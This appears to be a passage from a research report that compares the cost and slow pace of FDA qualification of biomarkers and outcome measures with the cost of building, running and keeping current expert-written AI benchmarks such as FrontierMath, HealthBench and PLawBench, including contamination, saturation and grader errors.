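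The total probably understates the labour, because the academics did the work alongside their teaching, research and clinics. It also excludes the cost of the trials themselves. At $41,000 per patient, repeating trials with 160,000 patients would cost about $6.6 billion, though this is only a rough guide because many of the originals were older and may have been cheaper. Pooling the existing records cost about $12.50 per patient ($2 million ÷ 160,000). A team that had to produce its own outcome data would need a far larger budget than SABRE's.

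Comparable prices for questionnaires are hard to find, even for PROMIS, a large set of patient questionnaires funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Citeline's *Clinical Outcome Assessments To Be Developed Under US FDA Grants* reports that the FDA has also awarded grants for standard outcome assessments that would be available to everyone for little or no money. According to AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities*, Allyson Berent of the Foundation for Angelman Syndrome Therapeutics told an FDA workshop that patients' organisations for rare diseases often pay to develop new biomarkers because companies don't share their data.

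### The FDA's qualification record

The FDA has a formal process, called qualification, for accepting a measure in a stated context of use. Once a measure is qualified, any company can use it in that context without justifying it again. Developers submit a letter of intent, then a plan for gathering evidence, and finally the full evidence. The FDA aims to review these in three, six and ten months, so the reviews alone would take 19 months even if all were on time. Developers do most of their own work between reviews.

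Yang, Bousnina and colleagues (2025) found in *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* that the FDA had qualified seven of the 86 outcome assessments on its list by October 2024. Qualification took six years on average, ranging from 4.3 to 8.4 years among the six with a known starting date. The average covers only the assessments that qualified, and one other reached the last stage and was rejected. All seven had entered the programme before the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 set up the current process.

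Qualification also gave developers less than they might have hoped. In its letters, the FDA accepted all seven assessments for "exploratory use" and asked for more work on how well they measure. Yang and colleagues found no drug for which a qualified assessment had been the primary endpoint, which decides whether a trial succeeds. The Kansas City questionnaire got furthest, with results on the labels of three drugs. The FDA's medical device centre had meanwhile accepted the same questionnaire as a primary or secondary endpoint for device trials. Yang and colleagues work at Genentech, a drug company that would benefit from a faster process, but their counts come from public FDA records.

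The record for biomarkers is similar. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) counted eight biomarkers that the FDA had qualified between the start of its Biomarker Qualification Program in 2007 and July 2025. About half of the 61 accepted projects were still at the first stage. After the FDA accepted a letter of intent, developers took a median of 32 months to submit a plan (31 months according to *The Biomarker Qualification Program*, a summary of the paper on the Friends of Cancer Research website). For surrogate endpoints, the median was 47 months, based on only four projects. Reviews of plans were also slow, taking a median of 14 months.

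The count rose soon after that study ended. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* lists three more biomarkers that the FDA qualified in late 2025: a blood marker of liver injury, an AI tool for liver biopsies, and bone density. Bone density was the first surrogate endpoint to qualify. The FDA (2026) counted 11 qualified biomarkers and eight outcome assessments on 1 January 2026. By the end of July, there were ten outcome assessments and the number of biomarkers had not changed, according to *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Deo, 2026).

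The agency is trying to make the work easier. In May 2026 it announced a biomarker "incubator" to pool data from many sources, starting with signs of drug-induced kidney injury. This could reduce the kind of delay that held up SABRE. The agency has also proposed commitments for 2028 to 2032 that would apply lessons from biomarker qualification to routine drug reviews and expand a programme for rare-disease endpoints. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes these commitments, which are tied to the renewal of drug review fees, in *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

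Qualification is voluntary, so the low counts do not mean that drug companies lack usable measures. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* notes that many biomarkers gain acceptance through the review of a single drug, and Yang and colleagues found unqualified assessments on drug labels. Companies evidently find it more attractive to get a measure accepted for their own drug than for everyone's use.

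### Why a company hesitates to pay

A company that validates a shared measure bears the cost, while its rivals get much of the benefit. In July 2025, the FDA allowed the biotechnology company Entera Bio to use bone density as the endpoint in a pivotal trial, five months before the measure qualified. IFP does not list Entera among the companies involved in SABRE.

But the prospect of helping rivals doesn't fully explain why SABRE had so little money. Replacing one fracture trial with a density trial would save at least $400 million ($500 million − $100 million). Suppose that in 2013 a company saw a 5% chance of saving $400 million 12 years later. Discounted by 10% a year, that chance would have been worth about $6.4 million, three times what SABRE raised.

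Time and access to data probably explain much of this. IFP points out that qualification can take longer than a company's whole programme in a disease, so the company may have left the field before the measure is ready. No company could have done SABRE's analysis with its own trials alone, and companies had little reason to give their records to a competitor. A company that already sells an osteoporosis drug might prefer expensive trials because they keep smaller rivals out, though there is no direct evidence of that motive in SABRE's case.

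Trying out an unproven measure can also hurt the prospects of the drug being tested. Michael Montalto of Amgen told a meeting in February 2026 that development teams worry about data from new biomarkers being "used against them", Pink Sheet reports. A drug might succeed on its main endpoint but look weak on the experimental one.

It is cheaper to negotiate with the FDA over a single drug. In its 2014 guidance, the FDA said that companies typically gathered only enough data to support a measure in their own case, which left others little to build on. The agency encouraged consortia instead, because members can share the cost even when none of them is sure of needing the measure soon. Yang and colleagues found that public-private partnerships had submitted 43% of the outcome assessments, academics 42% and private companies 15%. One non-profit, the Critical Path Institute, accounted for 22%.

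Companies are more willing to pay when they own the measuring technology. Two of the five surrogate endpoints in the FDA's programme had private sponsors when IFP reviewed them. Both concerned liver stiffness, and each sponsor owned the device or method that measured it. PathAI, the company behind the AI biopsy tool, spent five years getting it qualified. Early drafts of the 2016 law included a separate proprietary route, which industry favoured and the FDA opposed because of the resources it would need. John Stone, who worked on the law as a congressional staffer, said enthusiasm faded once that route was gone.

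### How far the comparison with AI holds

A benchmark score stands in for safe use roughly as bone density stands in for fractures. Both are quick to measure, but they are useful only if improving them improves the outcome. Training a model on a benchmark's questions can raise its score without making its advice safer, just as fluoride can raise bone density without preventing fractures.

Cancer research shows how easy it is to overrate a surrogate endpoint. Tumours shed fragments of DNA into the blood, and patients whose levels of this DNA fall tend to live longer. But a treatment's effect on these levels is a weaker guide to its effect on survival, according to data presented at a February 2026 meeting and described in AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*.

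A hospital could make the same mistake with AI. Its patients might do better when an AI system's advice scores well against a rubric, but only because easy cases produce both good advice and good outcomes. To choose between systems by their scores, the hospital would need to know whether switching to a higher-scoring system reduces harm.

Answering that question the way SABRE did would take many randomised trials, each comparing two AI systems, or one system with usual care. Each trial would supply one data point, pairing the difference in benchmark score with the difference in harm. Fifty trials at the drug-trial median of $19.0 million each would cost $950 million. AI trials could be much cheaper where patients are already coming to the clinic and their routine records include their outcomes. If each trial cost a tenth as much, which is only an assumption, the total would still be $95 million.

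Unlike drugs, AI systems are cheap to test repeatedly. The median cost of a clinic visit in a drug trial was about $3,600, and for that amount an evaluator can test a model on many short text cases. Repetition makes the score more precise, but it provides no evidence that the score predicts harm. For biomarkers, former FDA official Tala Fakhouri distinguishes analytical validation, which establishes that a test measures its target accurately, from clinical validation, which establishes that the target predicts an outcome. Cheap testing helps AI evaluators mostly with analytical validation.

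Stored medical records can help somewhat with the clinical part. Researchers can give a model a past patient's chart as it stood before the diagnosis and compare the model's advice with what later happened, but they cannot test a new drug on past patients. This method would catch a model that missed a cancer doctors later found, but it cannot replace a trial because it would not show what would have happened if the doctors had followed different advice.

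The speed of change is a harder problem, because developers release new models every few months, whereas a drug stays the same molecule for decades. A trial of one model may be out of date before publication. A validated measure should outlast a result about one product. The FDA's decision on bone density, for example, will apply to drugs not yet invented. A benchmark would be as useful only if the relationship between its scores and harm also held for future models.

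Researchers have a biological reason to expect this of bone density. Nearly all osteoporosis drugs either slow the breakdown of bone or stimulate new growth, and fluoride was an exception because it altered the bone's chemistry. AI researchers have no comparable reason to expect a higher score to mean safer advice, so a new training method could break the link between scores and safety without anyone noticing. Benchmarks also become less useful through contamination and saturation, which have no real counterpart in bone density. If preparing the plan alone took 47 months, as it did for surrogate endpoints at the FDA, many benchmarks would be obsolete before researchers had collected the evidence.

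Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition before the evidence is complete, based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in further studies. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* gives the example of the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi, which the FDA first approved in 2023 because it reduced a protein in the brain. The FDA granted full approval once confirmatory data were available.

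A health service could adopt an AI system on similar terms, with a stated context of use that names the task, the users and the model version. It could allow limited use if the system scored well on an expert-reviewed benchmark, and require a study of patient outcomes to keep using it. Each study would also help show whether the benchmark predicts harm. SABRE similarly got its data from trials that companies had run to get their own drugs approved.

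## What expert-written AI benchmarks have cost

Few teams that build AI benchmarks publish a budget. The lowest available figure is about $500, for 1,804 medical questions answered by doctors in Bangladesh. The highest is an outside estimate of $400,000 to $2 million for FrontierMath. Local wages explain part of the gap, and the amount of expert work on each item explains much of the rest. No benchmark in this range reached exam grade, so even the high totals are not the price of a test that could support a high-stakes decision.

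### Estimating FrontierMath from job advertisements

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced hundreds of problems from more than 60 mathematicians, including professors and International Mathematical Olympiad question writers. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a computer could check and that a model had less than a 1% chance of guessing. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. The announcement gives no budget.

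An outside estimate used two of Epoch AI's job advertisements. It put a project lead's pay at $100,000, rounded down from about seven months at $200,000 a year. Contributors reportedly earned $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, and full-time contributors also received a base of $2,000 a month. The estimate assumed 1,000 problems and three months of full-time work. The last row of the table below repeats the calculation with 300 problems.

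| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project lead | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Payments for 1,000 problems | $300,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Full-time contributors | None | 10, for $60,000 | 60, for $360,000 |
| Added overhead | None | 30% | 50% |
| Total | $400,000 | $858,000 | $2,190,000 |
| Total with 300 problems | $190,000 | $403,000 | $1,140,000 |

The weakest assumption is the number of problems. OpenAI, which funded the work, commissioned 300 questions, and the version that Epoch AI corrected in 2026 has 338. Using 300 roughly halves the total cost but raises the cost per problem from $400–$2,190 to $633–$3,800, because the fixed costs are spread over fewer problems. The original assumption would be more accurate if Epoch AI paid for many drafts that it later rejected, but it has not published the share of drafts it kept.

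The high case is also based on 60 mathematicians working as full-time contractors for three months, though professors would be unlikely to leave their jobs for a base of $2,000 a month. With 300 problems and ten full-time contributors, the high case falls to $690,000.

Other assumptions make the estimate too low. It has no separate line for peer reviewers or for the programmers who wrote the checking scripts. The low case includes no overhead, although any employer pays taxes and administrative costs. About $200,000 to $700,000 therefore seems reasonable for writing 300 problems, excluding the cost of review.

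When Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample of problems reviewed again, about 1 in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI's later audit found errors in 42%. If the same share of the original 300 had errors, the middle case of $403,000 paid for only 174 sound problems, at about $2,300 each, not counting the extra cost of repairing the others.

FrontierMath paid contributors by the problem, so their hourly pay depended on how long each problem took. A mathematician who spent ten hours on a problem would have earned $30 an hour at the lowest rate and $100 at the highest. Without knowing the hours, nobody can tell whether contributors were well paid or worked partly out of interest.

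### Legal benchmarks with published pay

Two Chinese legal benchmarks have much better cost data. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 850 questions on giving legal advice, analysing cases and drafting documents. The team recruited 39 legal experts, both practising lawyers and doctoral students, who had all passed China's national legal qualification exam. They adapted real cases and made the clients' accounts vague, emotional or incomplete, as real ones often are.

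One expert drafted each case and its reference answer, and another reviewed it without knowing who had written it. Senior experts settled any remaining disputes. Law professors then audited a random 20% of the cases. The questions have about 12,500 scoring criteria in total, or nearly 15 each.

Shi and colleagues report that each question took an average of three hours, with an estimated labour cost of more than 100 yuan. The 850 questions therefore took about 2,550 hours and cost at least 85,000 yuan, or about $12,000 at 7 yuan to the dollar. If the true cost was close to 100 yuan per question, the experts earned only about 33 yuan ($4.80) an hour. They describe the pay as consistent with market rates, and 100 yuan is only a minimum, so the real total may be much higher. At $100 an hour, the same work would cost $255,000.

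The complete labour budget for *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) was $2,030. The benchmark tests whether a model notices that a client has left out a decisive fact and asks about it. It started from 432 Chinese civil judgments. For each one, a language model drafted two conversations between a client and a lawyer, one complete and one with the decisive fact missing. Two experts with master's degrees in law worked on the project for $15 an hour.

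| Task | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing consultations from a preliminary study | 30 | $450 |
| Writing example consultations | 14 | $210 |
| Checking and correcting the benchmark | 24 | $360 |
| Checking the AI grader | 10 | $150 |
| Checking the AI model that plays the client | 20 | $300 |
| Total | 98 | $1,470 |

The remaining $560 went to 16 undergraduates in the preliminary study. They read the facts of real cases for two minutes, then described them from memory, as a client might. Law students mentioned 86.6% of the key details, and the others mentioned 68.1%. About half of the budget therefore paid for evidence that people without legal training leave out important facts. Many larger benchmarks lack similar evidence that they test a real problem.

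The experts checked the benchmark itself very quickly. They had 24 hours for 432 judgments, or three minutes and 20 seconds for each judgment and its two conversations. In that time, one expert had to compare both conversations with the facts, check that the missing detail prevented a conclusion, correct any mistakes and remove personal information. LexPilot's $2,030 is the cost of quickly checking machine-written text, so it is weak evidence of what expert-written items cost.

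Zhang and colleagues also saved money because judges had already heard the evidence and supplied the correct verdicts at public expense. A team testing advice on disputes that never reached court would have to pay experts to work out the answers.

### Medical benchmarks, mostly without budgets

*BANTMEDQA* (Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) reports pay rates for physicians in a low-wage country. The team collected 3,500 medical questions posted in public Facebook groups in Bangladesh and kept 2,000 after filtering. Ten general practitioners wrote answers averaging about 32 words, and two other doctors in the group rated each answer as adequate or inadequate. The team kept the 1,804 answers (90.2%) that both raters judged adequate.

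Doctors earned 20 taka per answer and 5 taka per rating. The total for the 2,000 questions was 60,000 taka (2,000 × 20 + 4,000 × 5), or about $500 at 120 taka to the dollar. That is about 28 cents per retained item. The total excludes the researchers' time spent collecting and anonymising the questions, as well as payments to the doctors who later graded the models.

Ahmed and colleagues put average earnings at 360 to 450 taka an hour ($3 to $3.75), which is not low by local standards. A newly recruited government doctor earns the equivalent of about 346 taka an hour under Bangladesh's 2026 pay scale.

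HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, involved far more physicians but has no comparable pay data. *New Benchmarks Envision the Future of AI in Healthcare* (Siegel, 2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build it. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, almost ten per conversation. A language model uses the criteria to grade each response.

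Estimating the labour cost requires assumptions about both hours and pay. If physicians spent an hour on each of the 5,000 conversations and earned $100 an hour, their labour would have cost $500,000, and each would have worked an average of about 19 hours.

PLawBench gives a rough check on the hours. Its experts took about 12 minutes per criterion, including time spent writing the case and the reference answer. At that pace, HealthBench's criteria would have taken about 9,900 hours to write, or two hours per conversation. Writing criteria for an existing conversation should be faster, so two hours is a reasonable upper estimate.

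Half an hour per conversation at $50 an hour would cost $125,000, while two hours at $200 would cost $2 million. The pay is especially uncertain because the physicians come from different countries, and a doctor in Dhaka might accept a small fraction of what a doctor in Boston would. These estimates cover only the physicians' work on the conversations and criteria. OpenAI also had to pay for engineering, checks on the grader, and answers written by physicians for comparison.

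MedHELM's cost is harder to estimate because much of its material already existed. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) assembled 35 benchmarks covering medical work from writing notes to billing. Seventeen were existing benchmarks, five were new versions of existing datasets, and 13 were new, 12 of which use health records.

The 29 clinicians who worked on Bedi and colleagues' suite of 35 benchmarks reviewed the list of tasks it should cover, not the items in all 35. They matched 96.7% of the subcategories to the intended categories and made 107 comments, after which the list grew from 98 tasks to 121. At an assumed two hours each and $100 an hour, their review would have cost $5,800. Bedi and colleagues report no hours for the 13 new benchmarks, which must have taken most of the work, so any estimate of the total cost would be a guess. The only dollar total they give, $11,739, is for running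 nine models through the suite.

Reusing a benchmark saves the cost of writing new items but carries over any existing errors. MedCalc-Bench was one of the parts of MedHELM where models scored lowest, and its faulty labels probably explain some of those low scores.

### The costs side by side

In the table, "reported" means the benchmark's makers gave the figure. "Calculated" totals are products of reported figures, and "assumed" totals also depend on guesses about hours or pay. All amounts are in US dollars, at roughly the prices of the year shown.

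| Benchmark | Field | Year | Items | Experts | Expert time per item | Pay | Total | What the total leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 2024 | "Hundreds" (300 commissioned) | Over 60 | Not published | $300–$1,000 a problem (outside report) | $400,000–$2 million (outside estimate); $190,000–$1.14 million with 300 problems (recalculated) | Separate costs of review, software and later repairs |
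| HealthBench | Medicine | 2025 | 5,000 conversations | 262 | 0.5–2 hours (assumed) | $50–$200 an hour (assumed) | $125,000–$2 million (assumed) | Engineering, grader checks, physicians' comparison answers |
| MedHELM | Medicine | 2025 | 35 benchmarks | 29 for the task list | Not published | $100 an hour (assumed) | $5,800 for the task list only (assumed) | Building the new benchmarks and the reused ones |
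| BanTMedQA | Medicine | 2026 | 1,804 questions | 10 | 4–5 minutes (calculated) | 20 taka an answer, 5 taka a rating (reported) | 60,000 taka, about $500 (calculated) | Collecting and anonymising questions, grading models |
| PLawBench | Law | 2026 | 850 questions | 39 | 3 hours (reported) | Over 100 yuan a question (reported) | Over 85,000 yuan, about $12,000 (calculated) | Researchers' time, computing |
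| LexPilot | Law | 2026 | 864 consultations | 2, plus 16 students | Under 2 minutes to check (calculated) | $15 an hour for experts (reported) | $2,030 (reported) | Researchers' time, AI drafting, the courts' work |

### Why the totals differ so much

Pricing the expert work at the same $100 an hour shows how much of the difference in cost comes from local pay. BanTMedQA's doctors worked for about 150 hours, which would have cost $15,000, 30 times the actual figure. LexPilot's 98 expert hours would have cost $9,800, and PLawBench would have cost $255,000.

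Even then, the cost per item would be about $8 for BanTMedQA, $11 for LexPilot and $300 for PLawBench. A doctor can answer a common question about a rash in two or three minutes, while a lawyer needs hours to write a case with several parties, a reference answer and 15 scoring criteria. FrontierMath problems also have to be new, very hard and impossible to guess, so only a small group of people can write them.

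Each additional reviewer adds to the cost. Each item in LexPilot had one expert check, while each of the 226 items in *KoBLEX*, a Korean legal benchmark (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), had four. *KoBLEX* used GPT-4o to draft questions that require several laws to answer. One legal expert revised each draft, and three others rated it for accuracy, relevance and other qualities. If each pass took 20 minutes at $100 an hour, the four passes would cost about $133 an item, or about $30,000 for the benchmark. Rejected drafts would add to that, because experts have to read them too.

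Rubrics multiply the reviewing work. NOHARM needed about 127 physician ratings for each of its 100 cases. If each rating took a minute and physicians were paid $100 an hour, the ratings would cost about $21,000, or $210 a case. That per-case cost is more than 20 times what an item in BanTMedQA would cost at the same wage, and it excludes selecting, rewriting and reviewing the cases.

BanTMedQA offers little evidence that its extra reviewers caught real mistakes. Raters rejected 5% of the 2,000 answers in each of two sets of ratings. If they had rejected answers at random, about five answers would have been rejected in both sets (2,000 × 0.05 × 0.05). The actual number was four, and the kappa was −0.011, which is no better than chance.

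Ahmed and colleagues point out that kappa can be misleading when almost every rating is positive, and they report a value of 0.894 for a different statistic, Gwet's AC1. They also took the cautious step of discarding every answer that either rater rejected. But the ratings provide no evidence that the two doctors identified the same bad answers, and a minute may be too short to identify them.

Some labour never appears in a budget. Most of MedHELM's many authors work at Stanford's medical school or its hospital system, so existing salaries probably covered much of the project. Prize budgets include the winners' awards but not the hours worked by entrants who won nothing. A team that wants the same work by a fixed date, from people it chooses, should expect to pay for all of it.

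### What scarce experts earn

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, working paper, May 2026) provides the best evidence on pay across several professions. It uses data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who did AI training and evaluation work through the company micro1. They earned an average of about 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 35% to 50% for the quarter of them with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks.

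A lawyer who normally earned the equivalent of $100 an hour would earn $115 to $125 for this work at the average premium. A specialist with the same normal pay but especially scarce skills might earn $135 to $150. A client would presumably pay more than that, because micro1 also has to cover recruitment, management and profit.

The company recruits and vets these professionals and sells their labour to AI developers, so it benefits from the belief that good evaluators are scarce and worth paying for. The figures also cover only people who accepted the work, so they exclude anyone who declined because they wanted, for example, double their normal pay. Part of the premium may make up for short, insecure contracts or the lack of benefits such as a pension.

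Difficulty seems to raise pay. Esposito and Zhang found that the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. They argue that when a test needs very hard items, thousands of less expert people cannot replace a hundred highly expert ones. The pay data fit that argument but do not prove it, because they do not show whether the better-paid people wrote items that separated strong models from weak ones.

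BanTMedQA's doctors also earned more than the normal local wage, though their pay was much lower. They earned 4% to 30% more per hour than a new government doctor, a range that includes micro1's average premium. The normal local wage therefore affects a budget much more than the premium does. A 25% premium adds $25 to every $100 of wages, while hiring in Bangladesh instead of the United States could cut the cost by more than 90%.

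Hiring experts where wages are low makes sense only if they know the setting where people will use the system. Doctors in Bangladesh are the right people to judge advice for patients there, but they may not know which drugs an American insurer covers or when a British doctor would refer a patient to hospital. The law varies even more by country, so a developer cannot use PLawBench's experts to write a cheap test of California law.

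### The level of evidence each benchmark reached

FrontierMath and PLawBench reached the expert-reviewed level, though FrontierMath's errors show how much the quality of review can vary. Neither benchmark has a justified pass mark, and PLawBench reports no scores for lawyers on the same test.

HealthBench has some features of an exam-grade test. OpenAI compared models with physicians working without AI, although this baseline is not a pass mark, and found that the AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. OpenAI describes one version, HealthBench Consensus, as "Validated by 2+ Physicians", and that version clearly reached the expert-reviewed level, but the label does not cover all 48,562 HealthBench criteria.

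Bedi and colleagues argue that HealthBench gives higher scores to long, cautious answers, which suit a chatbot that advises patients without a doctor better than an assistant working with one. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Nigam Shah, the senior author of MedHELM, called HealthBench and MedHELM "highly complementary" because HealthBench covers situations outside health systems. A hospital choosing software to write discharge notes would learn little from a high HealthBench score.

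MedHELM has no single level because different people made its 35 parts and checked them in different ways. Its list of tasks resembles the content plan of a licensing exam, but it rests on clinicians' opinions rather than a study of how they spend their time. The evidence for its AI grader is thin. Three language models graded open-ended answers, and the team compared their scores with clinicians' ratings of 56 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 among clinicians. With so few answers, the models' figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.69. On one of the two sets of answers, the models agreed with clinicians less than clinicians agreed with each other (0.31 against 0.46).

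BanTMedQA meets the definition of expert-reviewed, but the general practitioners' checks were very brief. KoBLEX had a more thorough review, though a language model wrote the drafts. LexPilot falls slightly short of that definition because a model wrote most of the text and only one expert checked each item.

None of these benchmarks is outcome-validated. LexPilot looks closest because it scores models against real court verdicts, but predicting a verdict is different from helping a client. A model could correctly predict that a client would lose and still fail to suggest a settlement that would have left them better off.

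## What it costs to run an evaluation and keep it current

A finished test still has to be run on every new model, and its questions become less useful as models improve. Running one leading model through a demanding test can cost more than $2,000 in computing fees. Writing replacement questions can cost far more. FrontierMath probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to write, and leading models had nearly mastered it within two years.

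### The price of a run

Some of the best cost data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, with nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Each run is one attempt at one task, so an attempt cost about $1.84 on average.

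Costs varied widely around that average. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running one agent through a whole benchmark cost between $0.31 and $180 for an airline customer-service test, and between $7.80 and $2,829 for GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants.

Part of the spread comes from the price of the model. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens (fragments of words), and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The rest depends largely on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and controls when the model tries again. One project that Hugging Face cites spent $22,000 comparing set-ups on identical tasks and found a 33-fold difference in cost. Spending more did not reliably improve results. On a web-browsing test, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

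Some of these dollar figures are too high. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that HAL's software had counted some model calls twice. This doubled the listed cost in 44 of the 94 leaderboard rows that Liu could match to stored logs, including one listed at $149.98 that actually cost $74.99. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error but had not recalculated the costs by early November 2026.

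The error also weakens an apparent confirmation of the $40,000 total. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) calculated a total of about $46,000 for 242 benchmark runs, which Hugging Face calls an independent reproduction, but it used HAL's own cost figures. If the error doubled all of those figures, the true total would be about $23,000.

Most HAL results also come from a single attempt at each task, which is not enough for a high-stakes decision. Hugging Face cites a customer-service test on which success fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight attempts. A hospital would care more about the 25% figure. Running every task eight times would raise HAL's bill to about $320,000.

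### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Question-and-answer tests used to be expensive too. HELM, a broad test of language models that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost between $85 and $10,926 in fees per commercial model. Other researchers then found that they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still get nearly the same ranking. Another team cut MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 and could still estimate scores to within about 2%. A small, well-chosen sample is enough because many of the thousands of short questions provide the same information about a model.

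Agent tests have much less to cut because many contain only 50 to 300 tasks. Shrinking those tests by a factor of 100 would leave three tasks at most. Each remaining task still needs a long session with many model calls. Results on one task are also a poor guide to results on another. Across the eight benchmarks Ndzomga studied, the average correlation between tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30. A sample of tasks that represents the full benchmark well for one scaffold may not do so for another.

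Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. The information a task provides about ability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the share of agents that solve it. This product is 0.25 for a task that half of them solve and about 0.05 for one that 95% solve. The filter removed 44% to 70% of tasks, so it would cut costs by a factor of roughly two to three if all tasks cost about the same to run.

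The shorter tests were much better at ranking agents than at predicting their scores. Even in the least favourable comparison, the best selection of tasks put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. But the best selection could predict 90% of the variation in full scores when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time, and only 54% when Ndzomga held out a random fifth of the agents.

A pass mark depends on the score itself, so a hospital could not use a shortened test that only ranks agents to judge whether any of them is good enough. The filter would also discard tasks that nearly every agent gets right. In medicine, these might include checking for a penicillin allergy, where a rare failure could kill a patient.

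### Human and model graders

Grading can cost more than running the agent. PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers and scores the work against 8,316 criteria. According to Hugging Face, running an agent based on OpenAI's o1 model costs about $8,000. Grading its work with o3-mini, a smaller model, costs $66 per paper, or $1,320 in all. Grading with o1 costs about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, about twice the cost of the run.

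Human graders would probably cost more. Assuming an expert spends two minutes on each criterion and earns $100 an hour, grading one agent would take 277 hours and cost about $27,700. The evaluator would have to pay that again for every new agent.

Evaluators can save money by having experts check the model grader on a sample of answers. NOHARM compared its grader with physicians on 1,410 labels. If each label took a minute and physicians were paid $100 an hour, one physician's time would cost $2,350. Evaluators would need to repeat the check after changing the grader, or when new models began writing very different answers.

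Some work is still too varied for models to grade. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* gives the example of the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare an AI system's work on real freelance projects with that of human freelancers.

Even graders that follow fixed rules can make errors. HAL's airline test scored an agent only when the conversation formally ended, and its general-purpose agent often closed conversations in a way that didn't trigger scoring. As a result, the software scored only 51% of that agent's attempts and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu scored the missing attempts, the agent's accuracy on the 41 tasks involving the airline's database rose from 30% to 43%, which erased a 13-point deficit against an agent built for the test. Liu needed only published logs and a few days, so this type of audit costs little compared with running the agents again.

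### Saturation and contamination

When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, none of the six leading models tested solved more than 2% of its problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The benchmark was then close to saturation. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains that a test can compare models only while they score in the middle of its range.

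FrontierMath's useful life of 22 months was shorter than its makers had expected. Earlier in 2026, when the best score was 50%, the FrontierMath team expected saturation in a year or two, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. At the middle estimate of $403,000 for writing 300 problems, FrontierMath cost about $18,000 per month of useful life ($403,000 ÷ 22).

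Repairs to the benchmark probably account for some of the jump from 40% to 94%. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Before the repairs, even a perfect model would have lost marks on problems with wrong reference answers, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

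Contamination raises scores without any gain in ability. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site but none of ten recent ones. The model had probably memorised the older ones.

FrontierMath's makers kept nearly all of its problems unpublished, but Besiroglu and colleagues disclose that OpenAI owns the 300 it commissioned. OpenAI had access to all of those problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI held back. A much lower score on the 50 problems with withheld solutions would suggest contamination. Still, most of the rise in scores is probably real, because AI systems have since solved open problems that had no published answer to memorise.

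New tests tend to cost more than the ones they replace. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that developers can no longer rely on tasks that are short, text-only, easy to grade, and done better by human experts than by models, and must give up at least one of those features. Longer tasks cost more to run, and tasks without a clear answer cost more to grade.

FrontierMath Erdős consisted of 68 open problems when it came out on 1 September 2026, and it gives each model up to 72 hours per problem. By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI. Future models may train on those solutions, so even a test made of unsolved problems needs replacement problems.

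Other fields show the same pattern. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) examined 52 benchmarks that developers had used to test three families of models. On 27 of them, at least one family had scored above 80%. All but two of the other 25 dated from 2024 or 2025.

Saturation is especially a problem for tests meant to rule out dangerous abilities. Anthropic had used such tests to show that its earlier models lacked the abilities that would place them at ASL-4, a risk level that requires stricter safeguards, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes how Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level colleague. They said no, but a survey of a developer's own staff is much weaker evidence than a test the model could have failed.

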